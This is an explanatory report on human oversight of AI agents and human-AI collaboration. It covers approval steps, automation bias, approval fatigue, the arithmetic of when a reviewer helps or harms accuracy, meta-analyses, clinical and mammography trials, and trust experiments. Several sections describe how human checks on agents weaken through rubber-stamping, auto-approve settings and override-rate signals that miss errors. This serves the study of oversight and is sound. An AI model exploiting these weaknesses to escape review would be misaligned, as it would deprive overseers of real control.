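# Human-AI Collaboration and Human Oversight of AI Agents: The Evidence on Accuracy, Trust, Adoption and Checking

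## What is claimed for human-AI collaboration, and what would test it?

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result, as when a radiologist reads a scan that a program has already marked, or a programmer reviews code that a language model wrote. Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser, a file editor or a firm's accounting software to carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent can make a payment as well as draft one, so its mistakes can take effect before anybody has seen them. The usual remedy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, correct or decide before the system's output takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended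 harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses also help train the model.

Developers, firms and governments claim that keeping a person in the loop has benefits beyond safety. Their combined claim has four links: an organisation puts a person in the loop; the person catches the system's errors; results improve and people come to trust the system; and because they trust it, they adopt it and keep using it. Each link could hold or fail without the others, and most statements of the claim don't mention catching errors.

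### Who makes the claim

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* that humans "should retain control over how their goals are pursued". In its example, an agent finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions and needs a person's approval before it cancels any. OpenAI (2026) promised businesses "trusted AI agents" when it announced a product called Presence, and let each customer set when an agent "needs approval, and when a person should take over".

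Businesses that build on such models link the approval step to adoption more openly. Salesforce's *Building Trusted Human-Agent Collaboration* describes a developer working with a coding agent while "approval gates stay in place", and says that decisions about ownership, visibility and control "shape whether people trust the system or avoid it". Aaron Airmet of the software company Vasion argued in *Trust, But Verify* that AI will not earn "the trust needed for adoption" unless firms add checkpoints where people verify its work and decide which actions go ahead. These are sellers' statements, and none of the three companies' announcements reports how many errors the approving person catches.

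Regulators also link trustworthiness to adoption. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, along with technical controls and testing. It concludes that firms that manage the risks properly "can adopt agentic AI with greater confidence". One purpose of the European Union's AI Act, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 1*, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise states that malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption".

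Others think people come to trust AI because they have seen it in use. When the White House (2025) released new rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer spoke of "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI". If he is right, a survey that finds more trust among users than among non-users is little evidence that trust led the users to adopt AI.

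### The terms, in one accounts department

A clerk who handles supplier invoices might use an AI agent that opens each invoice, reads off the supplier, the amount and the tax, chooses an account to charge and fills in an entry. Nothing is posted to the ledger or paid until the clerk clicks "approve".

The clerk is in the loop. Whether she provides human oversight is a separate matter. Human oversight means monitoring, checking, stopping or overriding a system, at any point before, during or after it acts. It can exist without an approval step: IMDA describes a range of arrangements, from a person who reviews every action, through one who approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, to one who merely observes while others audit the agent's actions afterwards. An approval step can equally exist without oversight. If the clerk cannot open the original invoice, or has four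 seconds for each entry, or gets a reprimand whenever she holds up a payment, she still clicks "approve" and the ledger is no safer for it. Mitchell and colleagues put the point flatly: "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". (EU law recognises the difference to the extent that the European Commission's text of *Article 14* demands that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems.)

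Trust and reliance are also distinct. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is willingness to depend on a system whose failure would cause harm, and reliance is acting on the system's output. The clerk may think the agent is unreliable but approve its entries because her manager counts entries per hour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls this "reliance without trust". She may also think highly of the agent but still compare every entry with its invoice because the auditors require it. A firm should want appropriate reliance from her, meaning that she accepts correct entries and rejects wrong ones, and more trust does not automatically lead to that.

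The clerk can fail to check in two ways that people often confuse. The first is automation bias, which means favouring a system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, an invoice reads 1,450 euros and the agent has entered 1,540, but the clerk looks at both, assumes she has misread the invoice, and approves. The second is automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than its actual reliability warrants. For example, after six months without a mistake, she no longer opens the invoices. A warning in red type might help with the first problem, but it would not help with the second if she has stopped reading the screen.

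Researchers also sort the resulting errors by what the system did. If the clerk follows a wrong entry, she makes a commission error. If she pays an invoice twice because she relied on the agent to flag duplicates and it didn't, she makes an omission error. The hardest mistakes to catch are silent defects, which are errors in AI-produced work that no visible signal reveals. For example, an entry may have the right total but the wrong account. The sums add up and the software accepts it, so only somebody who knows what the firm bought will see the problem.

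Approval fatigue is a decline in attention to repeated permission requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users "sometimes tune them out". An impatient firm may then switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each step, perhaps for every invoice under 500 euros. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task after relying on automation for it. After two years of clicking to approve, the clerk may no longer know which account to charge, and then she cannot check the agent's work even if she wants to.

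### Better than what?

The claim that results improve is meaningless without a stated comparison. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. If the clerk alone gets 92 entries in 100 right, the agent alone gets 96, and the agent with the clerk's approval gets 94, the firm has augmentation but not synergy. It can truthfully say that AI has made its clerk more accurate, but its ledger would have fewer errors if the agent worked alone.

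It may seem odd that a reviewer could make things worse. The arithmetic is simple. Let *e* be the share of the agent's entries that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the clerk catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct entries that she changes into wrong ones. The error rate after her review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

and this is lower than the agent's own error rate only if

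*d* > *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

With an agent that is wrong 4% of the time and a clerk who spoils 1% of the good entries, she must catch more than 24% of the errors before her review does any good. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, and she goes on spoiling 1% of the good entries, she must catch more than 99%. So a reviewer who was worth having last year can become a net source of error without any change in her own work. (The calculation treats all errors alike. A clerk who spoils ten trivial entries and stops one fraudulent payment may still earn her place.)

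In published experiments, human-AI combinations usually outperform people alone (augmentation) but not the better of the person or the AI working alone (synergy). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found this pattern. It persists in the meta-analysis's automated successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), where combinations score 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI.

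### Whose trust?

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* notes that trust always involves somebody who trusts, something trusted, and a purpose and setting. Statements of the four-link claim rarely specify who does the trusting, and the accounts department has at least three candidates.

The clerk is the user, and how closely she checks shows how much she trusts the system. The supplier waiting for payment is affected by the decision but may never see the system, and may know only that "a member of staff reviews every invoice". The finance director acts for the organisation that buys the system, and she shows her trust by signing a contract. Salesforce seems to mean users when it writes of people who trust a system or avoid it. Barbaccia meant the public. OpenAI (2026) was addressing buyers when it launched its Frontier platform for agents and told enterprises that permissions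 and guardrails make it possible to use agents "confidently in sensitive and regulated environments". João Moura, chief executive of the agent platform CrewAI, was also addressing buyers when he told an interviewer in Channel Insider's *CrewAI CEO* that the biggest barrier to adoption is "production-grade confidence", not capability.

A study of one of these groups cannot replace a study of another, because their trust can move in opposite directions. The approval step may reassure the supplier and the director because they imagine a careful clerk, but if the clerk comes to trust the agent, she has less reason to be careful. IMDA warns of this automation bias, a tendency to over-trust a system, especially one that "has performed reliably in the past". For the user, then, trust at the end of the chain can weaken the checking near its start. The supplier's and the director's trust may not depend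 on the checking itself. Even if the reviewer catches nothing, her presence could be enough for them to trust the system and for the firm to adopt it.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest way to find out whether people catch errors is to plant some. In an error-seeded experiment, the researcher inserts known mistakes into the agent's entries, asks clerks to review them, and counts both the mistakes they catch and the good entries they spoil. No other method measures *d* and *f* directly with so little difficulty. But the results may not hold in ordinary work. Clerks who know they are in an experiment may look harder than usual. A researcher who needs enough errors to count may plant them in one in five entries when the real rate is one in a hundred, and people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to keep looking. Planted errors may also be easier to see than the silent defects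 an agent produces by itself. Nor can an afternoon's session show how clerks will perform in the sixth month or whether the firm will renew its contract.

Usage logs have the opposite strengths, since they cover real work over long periods without an experimenter present. But a logged approval shows only that a clerk clicked, not whether the clerk read the invoice first. IMDA suggests that firms track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, and treats a low override rate or a short response time as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. These signs are useful as warnings, but they don't measure how well reviewers catch errors. A clerk who overrides one entry in a hundred may be catching every error of an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, or a fifth of the errors of an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The override rate is the same in both cases, and somebody has to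 check the invoices to tell them apart. Developers' logs have the same limit. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in roughly twice as often, but those rates don't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

Even when researchers know the right answer, they can't tell from acceptance alone whether a person relied on the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, points out that a person may accept a suggestion because she had already reached the same conclusion. To separate agreement from reliance, researchers have to record her own answer before she sees the system's. A common measure that uses this first answer is the weight of advice, which divides the distance she moves towards the advice by the distance between the advice and her first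 answer. If a clerk expects a freight bill of 1,000 euros, the agent proposes 1,400 and she settles on 1,300, the weight is 300/400, or 0.75. This is a good measure of how much the advice influenced her, but it doesn't show whether 1,400 was correct. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* also argues that researchers who reported it as a measure of trust were measuring reliance.

Field trials can test whether results improve in practice. A firm could randomly assign invoices to the clerk alone, the agent alone or the two together, then audit a sample from each group against the original documents. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised comparisons of these three conditions, arguing that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. Many firms will leave out the agent working alone because that condition is risky. Without it, they can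 test whether the pair outperforms the clerk alone (augmentation), but not whether it outperforms both the clerk alone and the agent alone (synergy). Any errors the auditors miss will also be counted as correct entries. And if the ledger improves, the firm cannot tell from that alone whether the clerk caught the agent's mistakes or the agent simply made fewer than the clerk used to.

Researchers measure trust mainly with surveys, which is reasonable because nobody can observe an attitude directly. Survey answers are less reliable as evidence of behaviour. TechRadar, reporting on Microsoft's research into AI at work, says that 87% of what Microsoft calls "Frontier Professionals" treat AI-generated content as a starting point and not a final answer. That figure is based on people's descriptions of their own habits. Learning how many of them find mistakes would require planting errors in the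 content and counting how many people catch them. Experiments in which people read about a decision and rate how far they would trust it can isolate the effect of a human reviewer. To test the claim that caught errors are what earn the trust, these experiments would need to vary whether the reviewer catches anything, separately from whether a reviewer is present.

People's stated trust in an agent also doesn't establish whether they use it. A supplier can distrust the agent but use it because there is no other way to get paid, and a clerk can praise it in a questionnaire and then go back to her spreadsheet. Evidence on adoption has to come from purchases, renewals and continued use, and it has to separate voluntary use from use ordered by a manager. Even then, a correlation between trust and use would not rule out Barbaccia's reading. To do that, researchers would have to change something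 that affects trust, such as the power to correct the agent, for some people and not for others, and then see who is still using the system months later.

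## Are people and AI together more accurate than either alone?

Turned round to count right results instead of wrong ones, the accounts clerk's error-rate formula fits any reviewer of an AI system. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *r* the share of its right outputs that the person accepts, and *c* the share of its wrong outputs that she repairs. Supposing that a right output always ends up wrong once she rejects it, the two together are right with probability

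*a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *c*.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 97% of an AI's right outputs and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the pair is right 91.3% of the time (0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.913), which is better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the pair is right 95.9% of the time (0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.959), about two percentage points worse than the AI alone.

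| AI alone | Pair | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.9% | +9.9 |
| 80% | 85.6% | +5.6 |
| 90% | 91.3% | +1.3 |
| 96% | 94.7% | −1.3 |
| 98% | 95.9% | −2.1 |

The pair's accuracy rises in every row, but only by *r* − *c*, here 0.57 of a point, for each point the AI gains. The AI alone becomes more accurate than the pair once its accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + 1 − *r*), which is 93% here. Above about 97%, the pair would be less accurate than the AI even if this reviewer corrected every AI error, because she would still spoil 3% of its many right outputs. The pair could then do better than the AI only if she left more of the right outputs alone.

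The formula works best for yes-or-no tasks, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one, which makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. In open-ended work, a doctor may dismiss a correct suggestion and still reach the same diagnosis later, or spot a mistake and replace it with another. *r* and *c* can also change as the AI improves, because its remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to see, or because people may learn to interfere less. When the person writes the prompts, she also affects *a*.

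### What 106 experiments found

Some of the broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a task or interface.

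Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small studies. A *g* of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other. The correction multiplies the result by roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the number of participants, which shrinks it by about 4% when there are 20 participants. The number of percentage points that a given *g* represents depends on how much scores vary. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points, but the loss would be far smaller on a task where everybody scores about the same.

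On average, the combinations did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of unaided people. But the combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). So there was augmentation but no synergy, and on the measures the experimenters chose, users would on average have got better results by using only whichever of the two did better alone.

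The negative result is fairly robust. Leaving out any single effect size, experiment or paper moved it only between −0.28 and −0.19, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured one kind of result. They did find signs of this for augmentation and did not correct for it, so 0.64 may be too high. There is also a small bias against synergy, because when the person and the AI perform about equally well, the one with the better measured average is sometimes just the luckier one, which sets the baseline slightly too high.

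Both averages are a poor guide to any particular case. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, and the factor that explained the most was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When the person did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though the AI's help still improved on what people achieved alone, and by more than usual (*g* = 0.74).

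In one experiment in the collection, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the pair was less accurate than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair was more accurate than either alone.

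The formula shows that people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the hotel task, where accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, they must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but the bird and hotel results fit it well.

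The results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination performed worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of −0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image, it performed better, with an effect size of 0.19. The gain in creation tasks could be zero (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, on only 34 effect sizes), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that creative work includes much routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea, but in most of the decision tasks both made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but the interval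 was far too wide to support a conclusion.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no detectable difference on average, and neither did showing them how confident the AI was, although researchers had spent much effort on both features. Whether the participants were experts or members of the public also made no detectable difference. In these data, what matters is whether the person is better than the particular AI at the particular task. Depending on how good the AI is, a specialist can be worse than it and an amateur can be better, so the result does not mean that expertise is worthless.

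### Is the comparison fair?

Some of the best objections came from the paper's own referees, whose reports Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*. The manuscript they first reviewed covered 25 papers, proposed a ratio as a new test of human-AI performance, and included experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One referee objected that papers from a single year were too narrow a base, and another that the GPT-3 experiments explained nothing about when or why combining people and AI helps. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the experiments and the ratio and enlarged the review.

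A third referee objected to the use of average accuracy. The referee argued that people insist on human involvement in bail decisions or radiology because of what happens in rare cases, which average accuracy ignores, and that in software "even errors at a 1% or 0.1% rate can cripple" a system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by how much harm they cause. They had no such measure for the 370 effect sizes they had collected, so the objection still limits what readers can conclude from the average.

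If the AI is right 98% of the time and the reviewer repairs 40% of its errors, she removes 8 errors in every 1,000 outputs and introduces about 29. Her review reduces the total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 3.7 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That is quite plausible in a hospital or a payments department, but it has to be true of the errors she repairs, not the ones she misses.

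A related complaint is that synergy is too strict a test. Where law or prudence rules out letting an AI act alone, the person can't be removed, so augmentation is the comparison that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point. They adopted the term "augmentation" after a referee objected to their original term, "weak synergy", on the grounds that people write better with Word and search better with Google, but nobody calls that synergy. Still, an organisation that says it keeps a person in the loop for accuracy has committed itself to the stricter test.

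The experiments are also unlike most jobs. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and recorded how each study had treated its participants. All 370 effect sizes came from people doing a single task at a time in an artificial laboratory or online setting. Participants typically came for one session, got no practice, judged a median of 30 cases and never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance of finding out where the AI was weak.

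Ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer, nearly always after each case. In those studies, the combination scored 0.12 above the better partner, compared with 0.17 below in the others. The gap was wider in conditions where people also saw an explanation from the AI. The combination then scored 0.30 above the better partner with feedback and 0.31 below without it. This could account for the null result on explanations, which may help people who can check them against the correct answer and mislead people who can't.

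These numbers are too uncertain to rely on. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the ten studies may differ from the rest in some other way. When Berger and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's moderators to their model one at a time to check for this, the direction of the result did not change, but they describe it as correlational and call for experiments. Feedback after every case is also not obviously more realistic than no feedback, since a clerk who charges an invoice to the wrong account may never hear about it.

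The reanalysis suggests that people and AI can improve on each other's judgements. Berger and colleagues point out that synergy is well documented when researchers collect a person's judgement and an AI's judgement independently and combine them by a statistical rule. The two make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can improve accuracy. The synergy tends to disappear when a person does the combining while looking at the AI's answer.

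### Doctors with a language model

The meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, a few months after chatbots came into wide use. Since then, several groups have run randomised trials in which doctors work through cases with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The study that drew the most attention tested a model that is now outdated. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, and half could use only their usual sources. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next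 steps. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the whole answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%.

This finding supports less than is often claimed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, and that nobody tested why the doctors scored lower than the model. The model's 92% score also comes from only three runs. More importantly, Goh and colleagues refined the prompt before those runs, whereas the doctors improvised theirs, and 14 of the 50 had used the model at most once before. The model may therefore have given better answers when tested alone than it gave the doctors. The scoring also gave no marks for missing answers, which favours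 a system that always fills in every answer.

A trial led from Lahore, Pakistan, found a far larger benefit. According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 licensed doctors completed it between December 2024 and May 2025, with 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% on average and those with conventional resources 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, with an interval from 22.8 to 32.2. The model cost them no extra time. LUMS, the university that led the trial, names the model as GPT-4o and the journal that published the results as *Nature Health*. (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the lead researcher, dates the paper to 2024 in the summary of his talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, which can't be right for a trial that ended in May 2025.)

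The trial shows that trained doctors do much better with a model than without one. Qazi's summary also credits the 27.5 points to training in AI, but the design doesn't support that, because doctors in both groups had taken the same 20-hour course, which covered how to recognise the model's mistakes. Only access to the model differed between the groups. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that had the model but hadn't taken the course.

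Training may well have helped, but comparing the Lahore trial with the American one also can't show how much. Untrained doctors gained 2 points in the American trial and trained doctors gained 27.5 in Lahore, but the Lahore trial used a newer model. Its doctors also started from a much lower score, 43% against 74%, and so had more room to gain. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern whenever the AI was clearly better at the task than the people.

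In each of these studies, the AI alone scored higher than the people using it. In Lahore the gap was 11.5 points (interval 5.5 to 17.5), even though the doctors using the model had taken a careful course and did much better than unaided doctors. Yet LUMS reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these involved "red flags, contextual factors" that it seemed to have missed. The doctors would have beaten the AI overall if they had been able to tell which cases these were and had left its answer alone in the rest. Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed a system to address this problem for a trial with 70 clinicians. The doctor and the AI each reach a diagnosis independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two.

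Trials with other tasks had results between those of the American and Lahore trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients, which required weighing tests and treatments against risks. Access to GPT-4 helped them, though Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) describe the benefit as modest in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

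Cusacovich and colleagues used spoken consultations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with a patient simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened to about half of them and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 57% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about a tenth longer.

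The comparison favors the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, though they would in a real surgery, and the cases were chosen to be difficult. One of the three researchers also works for the company that makes the system. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was old by the time the study appeared in September 2026, so a current model might do better. Doctors can follow a wrong suggestion as easily as a right one, so the assistant may have made some answers worse even though the average improved.

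### Breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial with more than 105,000 women, used AI with real patients to determine how many radiologists read each examination. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every set of images. In the trial's AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Radiologists still made every decision.

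The group with AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with 44% less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have done harm, so the trial also counted cancers that came to light between one screening and the next, which include those that the readers missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

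This is much stronger evidence of augmentation than any set of written cases can give. It isn't evidence of synergy, because no women had their images read by the program alone. We also can't learn much from it about approval steps, because the radiologists weren't approving finished AI decisions. They still read the images themselves, and the AI spared them a second reading of some.

### People working with agents

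The arithmetic is harder to apply to the work of AI agents, because a travel plan or an advertisement isn't simply right or wrong. Two projects have measured how well people and agents work together, but each lacks the comparison that the other includes.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to make advertisements either with another person or with an AI agent that could write messages, edit text and generate images in a shared workspace. People working with an agent produced more per person and wrote better copy, but pairs of people produced better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where better text and better images both drew more clicks. The study had no agents working alone, so it can't show whether the people improved on what the agent would have made.

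Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) compared a person and an agent working together with an agent working alone. Their *Collaborative Gym* is software that lets a person and an agent both act on the same document or table and message each other at any time. They tested it on planning trips, analysing tables and writing surveys of related research. With the best agents, users preferred the joint result to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for tables and 66% for research surveys.

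Those margins are large, and the one for travel planning is the largest, probably because only the traveller knows that she hates early flights and an agent working alone has to guess. The person may help mainly by supplying information the agent lacks, rather than by catching its errors. A collaborator has much less to add to an invoice that already contains everything the agent needs. The results also measure users' preferences rather than accuracy, and a user may like a table she helped to make without noticing that a column is wrong.

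### What stronger models change

The results above suggest that augmentation should grow as AI systems improve, because people will get better advice. Synergy should become rarer, because each task on which the AI overtakes the person moves from the group where combinations gained 0.46 to the group where they lost 0.54. *AutoAnalysis* has a larger average shortfall than the original meta-analysis (0.35 against 0.23), which is consistent with this prediction, but it draws on a different set of studies, so better models may not be the cause.

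In medicine, the accuracy of AI working alone has been rising quickly. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a study by Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026. A language model and physicians diagnosed 76 emergency patients from their written records at first triage, when least is known. The model gave the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 50.0% to 55.3%. Microsoft claims that its own system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Both comparisons are between doctors and AI working separately, so they don't show how doctors would use the AI's answers.

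As the AI becomes more accurate, a doctor has to be better at leaving its right answers alone. If the AI is right in 67% of cases, a doctor who corrects 40% of its errors can wrongly overrule almost 20% of its right answers before the two together become less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right in 98% of cases, that limit falls to 0.8%. A doctor who then checks harder and overrules the AI more often can easily make things worse, unless the few remaining errors are very serious.

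The exception is work where the person has information that the AI lacks. In the emergency study, the model and the physicians received the same text. This was fair to both, but it removed the advantage of being at the bedside, where a physician can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe. Brodeur and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning about text and want prospective trials before anyone relies on the model in practice. The cases where the doctors in Lahore did better suggest that researchers might look for synergy in such trials where the AI never receives relevant facts or doesn't recognize their importance.

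## Does a human in the loop make people trust AI decisions more?

Patients, benefit claimants and job applicants rarely see accuracy figures for the systems that affect them. At most, they hear that a person was involved. Researchers can isolate the effect of that statement by giving everyone the same case and changing only what they say about the human. People often trust AI more when they hear that a human is involved, but they often trust a human less when they hear that AI is involved.

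### An assurance in Japan, a label in Britain

Reviews cite an online experiment that Naomi Aoki published in 2021 as evidence that a human in the loop raises trust. The experiment concerned the use of AI to help prepare nursing care plans in Japan. Aoki assured some respondents, but not others, that humans were still in the decision loop. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on AI in the public sector, reports that respondents who received this assurance were more likely than the others to trust an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI. Aoki also varied the reasons given for using AI, but this had little clear effect.

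Aoki's measure counts people who prefer the AI-assisted plan. The assurance could have had a substantial effect, for example by raising that share from 20% to 30%, and still left most people not preferring the plan. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, another review, attributes the result to a sense of control and groups it with an experiment in which people objected less to an imperfect algorithm once they could adjust its output. But Aoki's respondents could not adjust anything themselves, and any control belonged to care staff they had never met.

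Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that a doctor's involvement didn't make people trust AI advice more. They ran one study with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and another with 1,230 people who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked an online health service about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and got a reply. Everybody read the same replies, but a third believed that a doctor had written them, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had produced them together. The second study described the joint replies as a chatbot's answers "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor".

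The table gives the differences between average ratings in the first study as Cohen's *d*, which, like Hedges' *g*, counts in standard deviations.

| Labels compared | Reliability | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor above AI | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Doctor above doctor with AI | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Doctor with AI above AI | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

These effects are small. A randomly chosen reader from the "doctor" group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the "AI" group roughly 58% of the time. The labels had no detectable effect on how easy people found the advice to understand. The second study had the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI had played any part in it (*d* of at least 0.31).

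The comparison between AI alone and AI with a doctor is the most direct test of whether human review earns trust. With 350 people in each group, the test result Reis and colleagues report implies that the two averages differed by less than 0.08 standard deviations, and that a true benefit much above 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. The doctor's revision may have reassured people slightly, but far too little to offset the effect of mentioning AI.

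All the replies were ChatGPT 3.5 drafts that a physician had edited, added to and checked for accuracy. Only the "doctor with AI" label described this correctly, and people who saw it rated the advice lower than people who believed that a doctor had written it. The model is long out of date, but that hardly affects the comparison, because everyone read the same text. Changes in public attitudes to AI since 2024 could affect it more.

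### Adding a person to AI, or AI to a person

The two experiments used different baselines, which helps reconcile their results. Aoki compared responses to AI with and without an assurance of human involvement. Reis and colleagues made a similar comparison between their two AI labels, but they also included a group that believed no AI was involved. That group viewed the doctor more favorably than the group told that the doctor worked with AI.

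The same researchers then tested how people judge doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a scale from 1 to 5, trustworthiness fell from 3.88 without AI to between 3.61 and 3.66 with it, even when the doctor used it only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 without AI to 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, and to about 3.15 when the doctor used it for diagnosis or treatment.

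Suspecting that AI was involved may have the same effect as an explicit label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an earlier study in which participants read AI-generated replies, some of them labeled as written by a human. The more strongly readers suspected that AI had edited a reply labeled as human, the less empathetic they found it.

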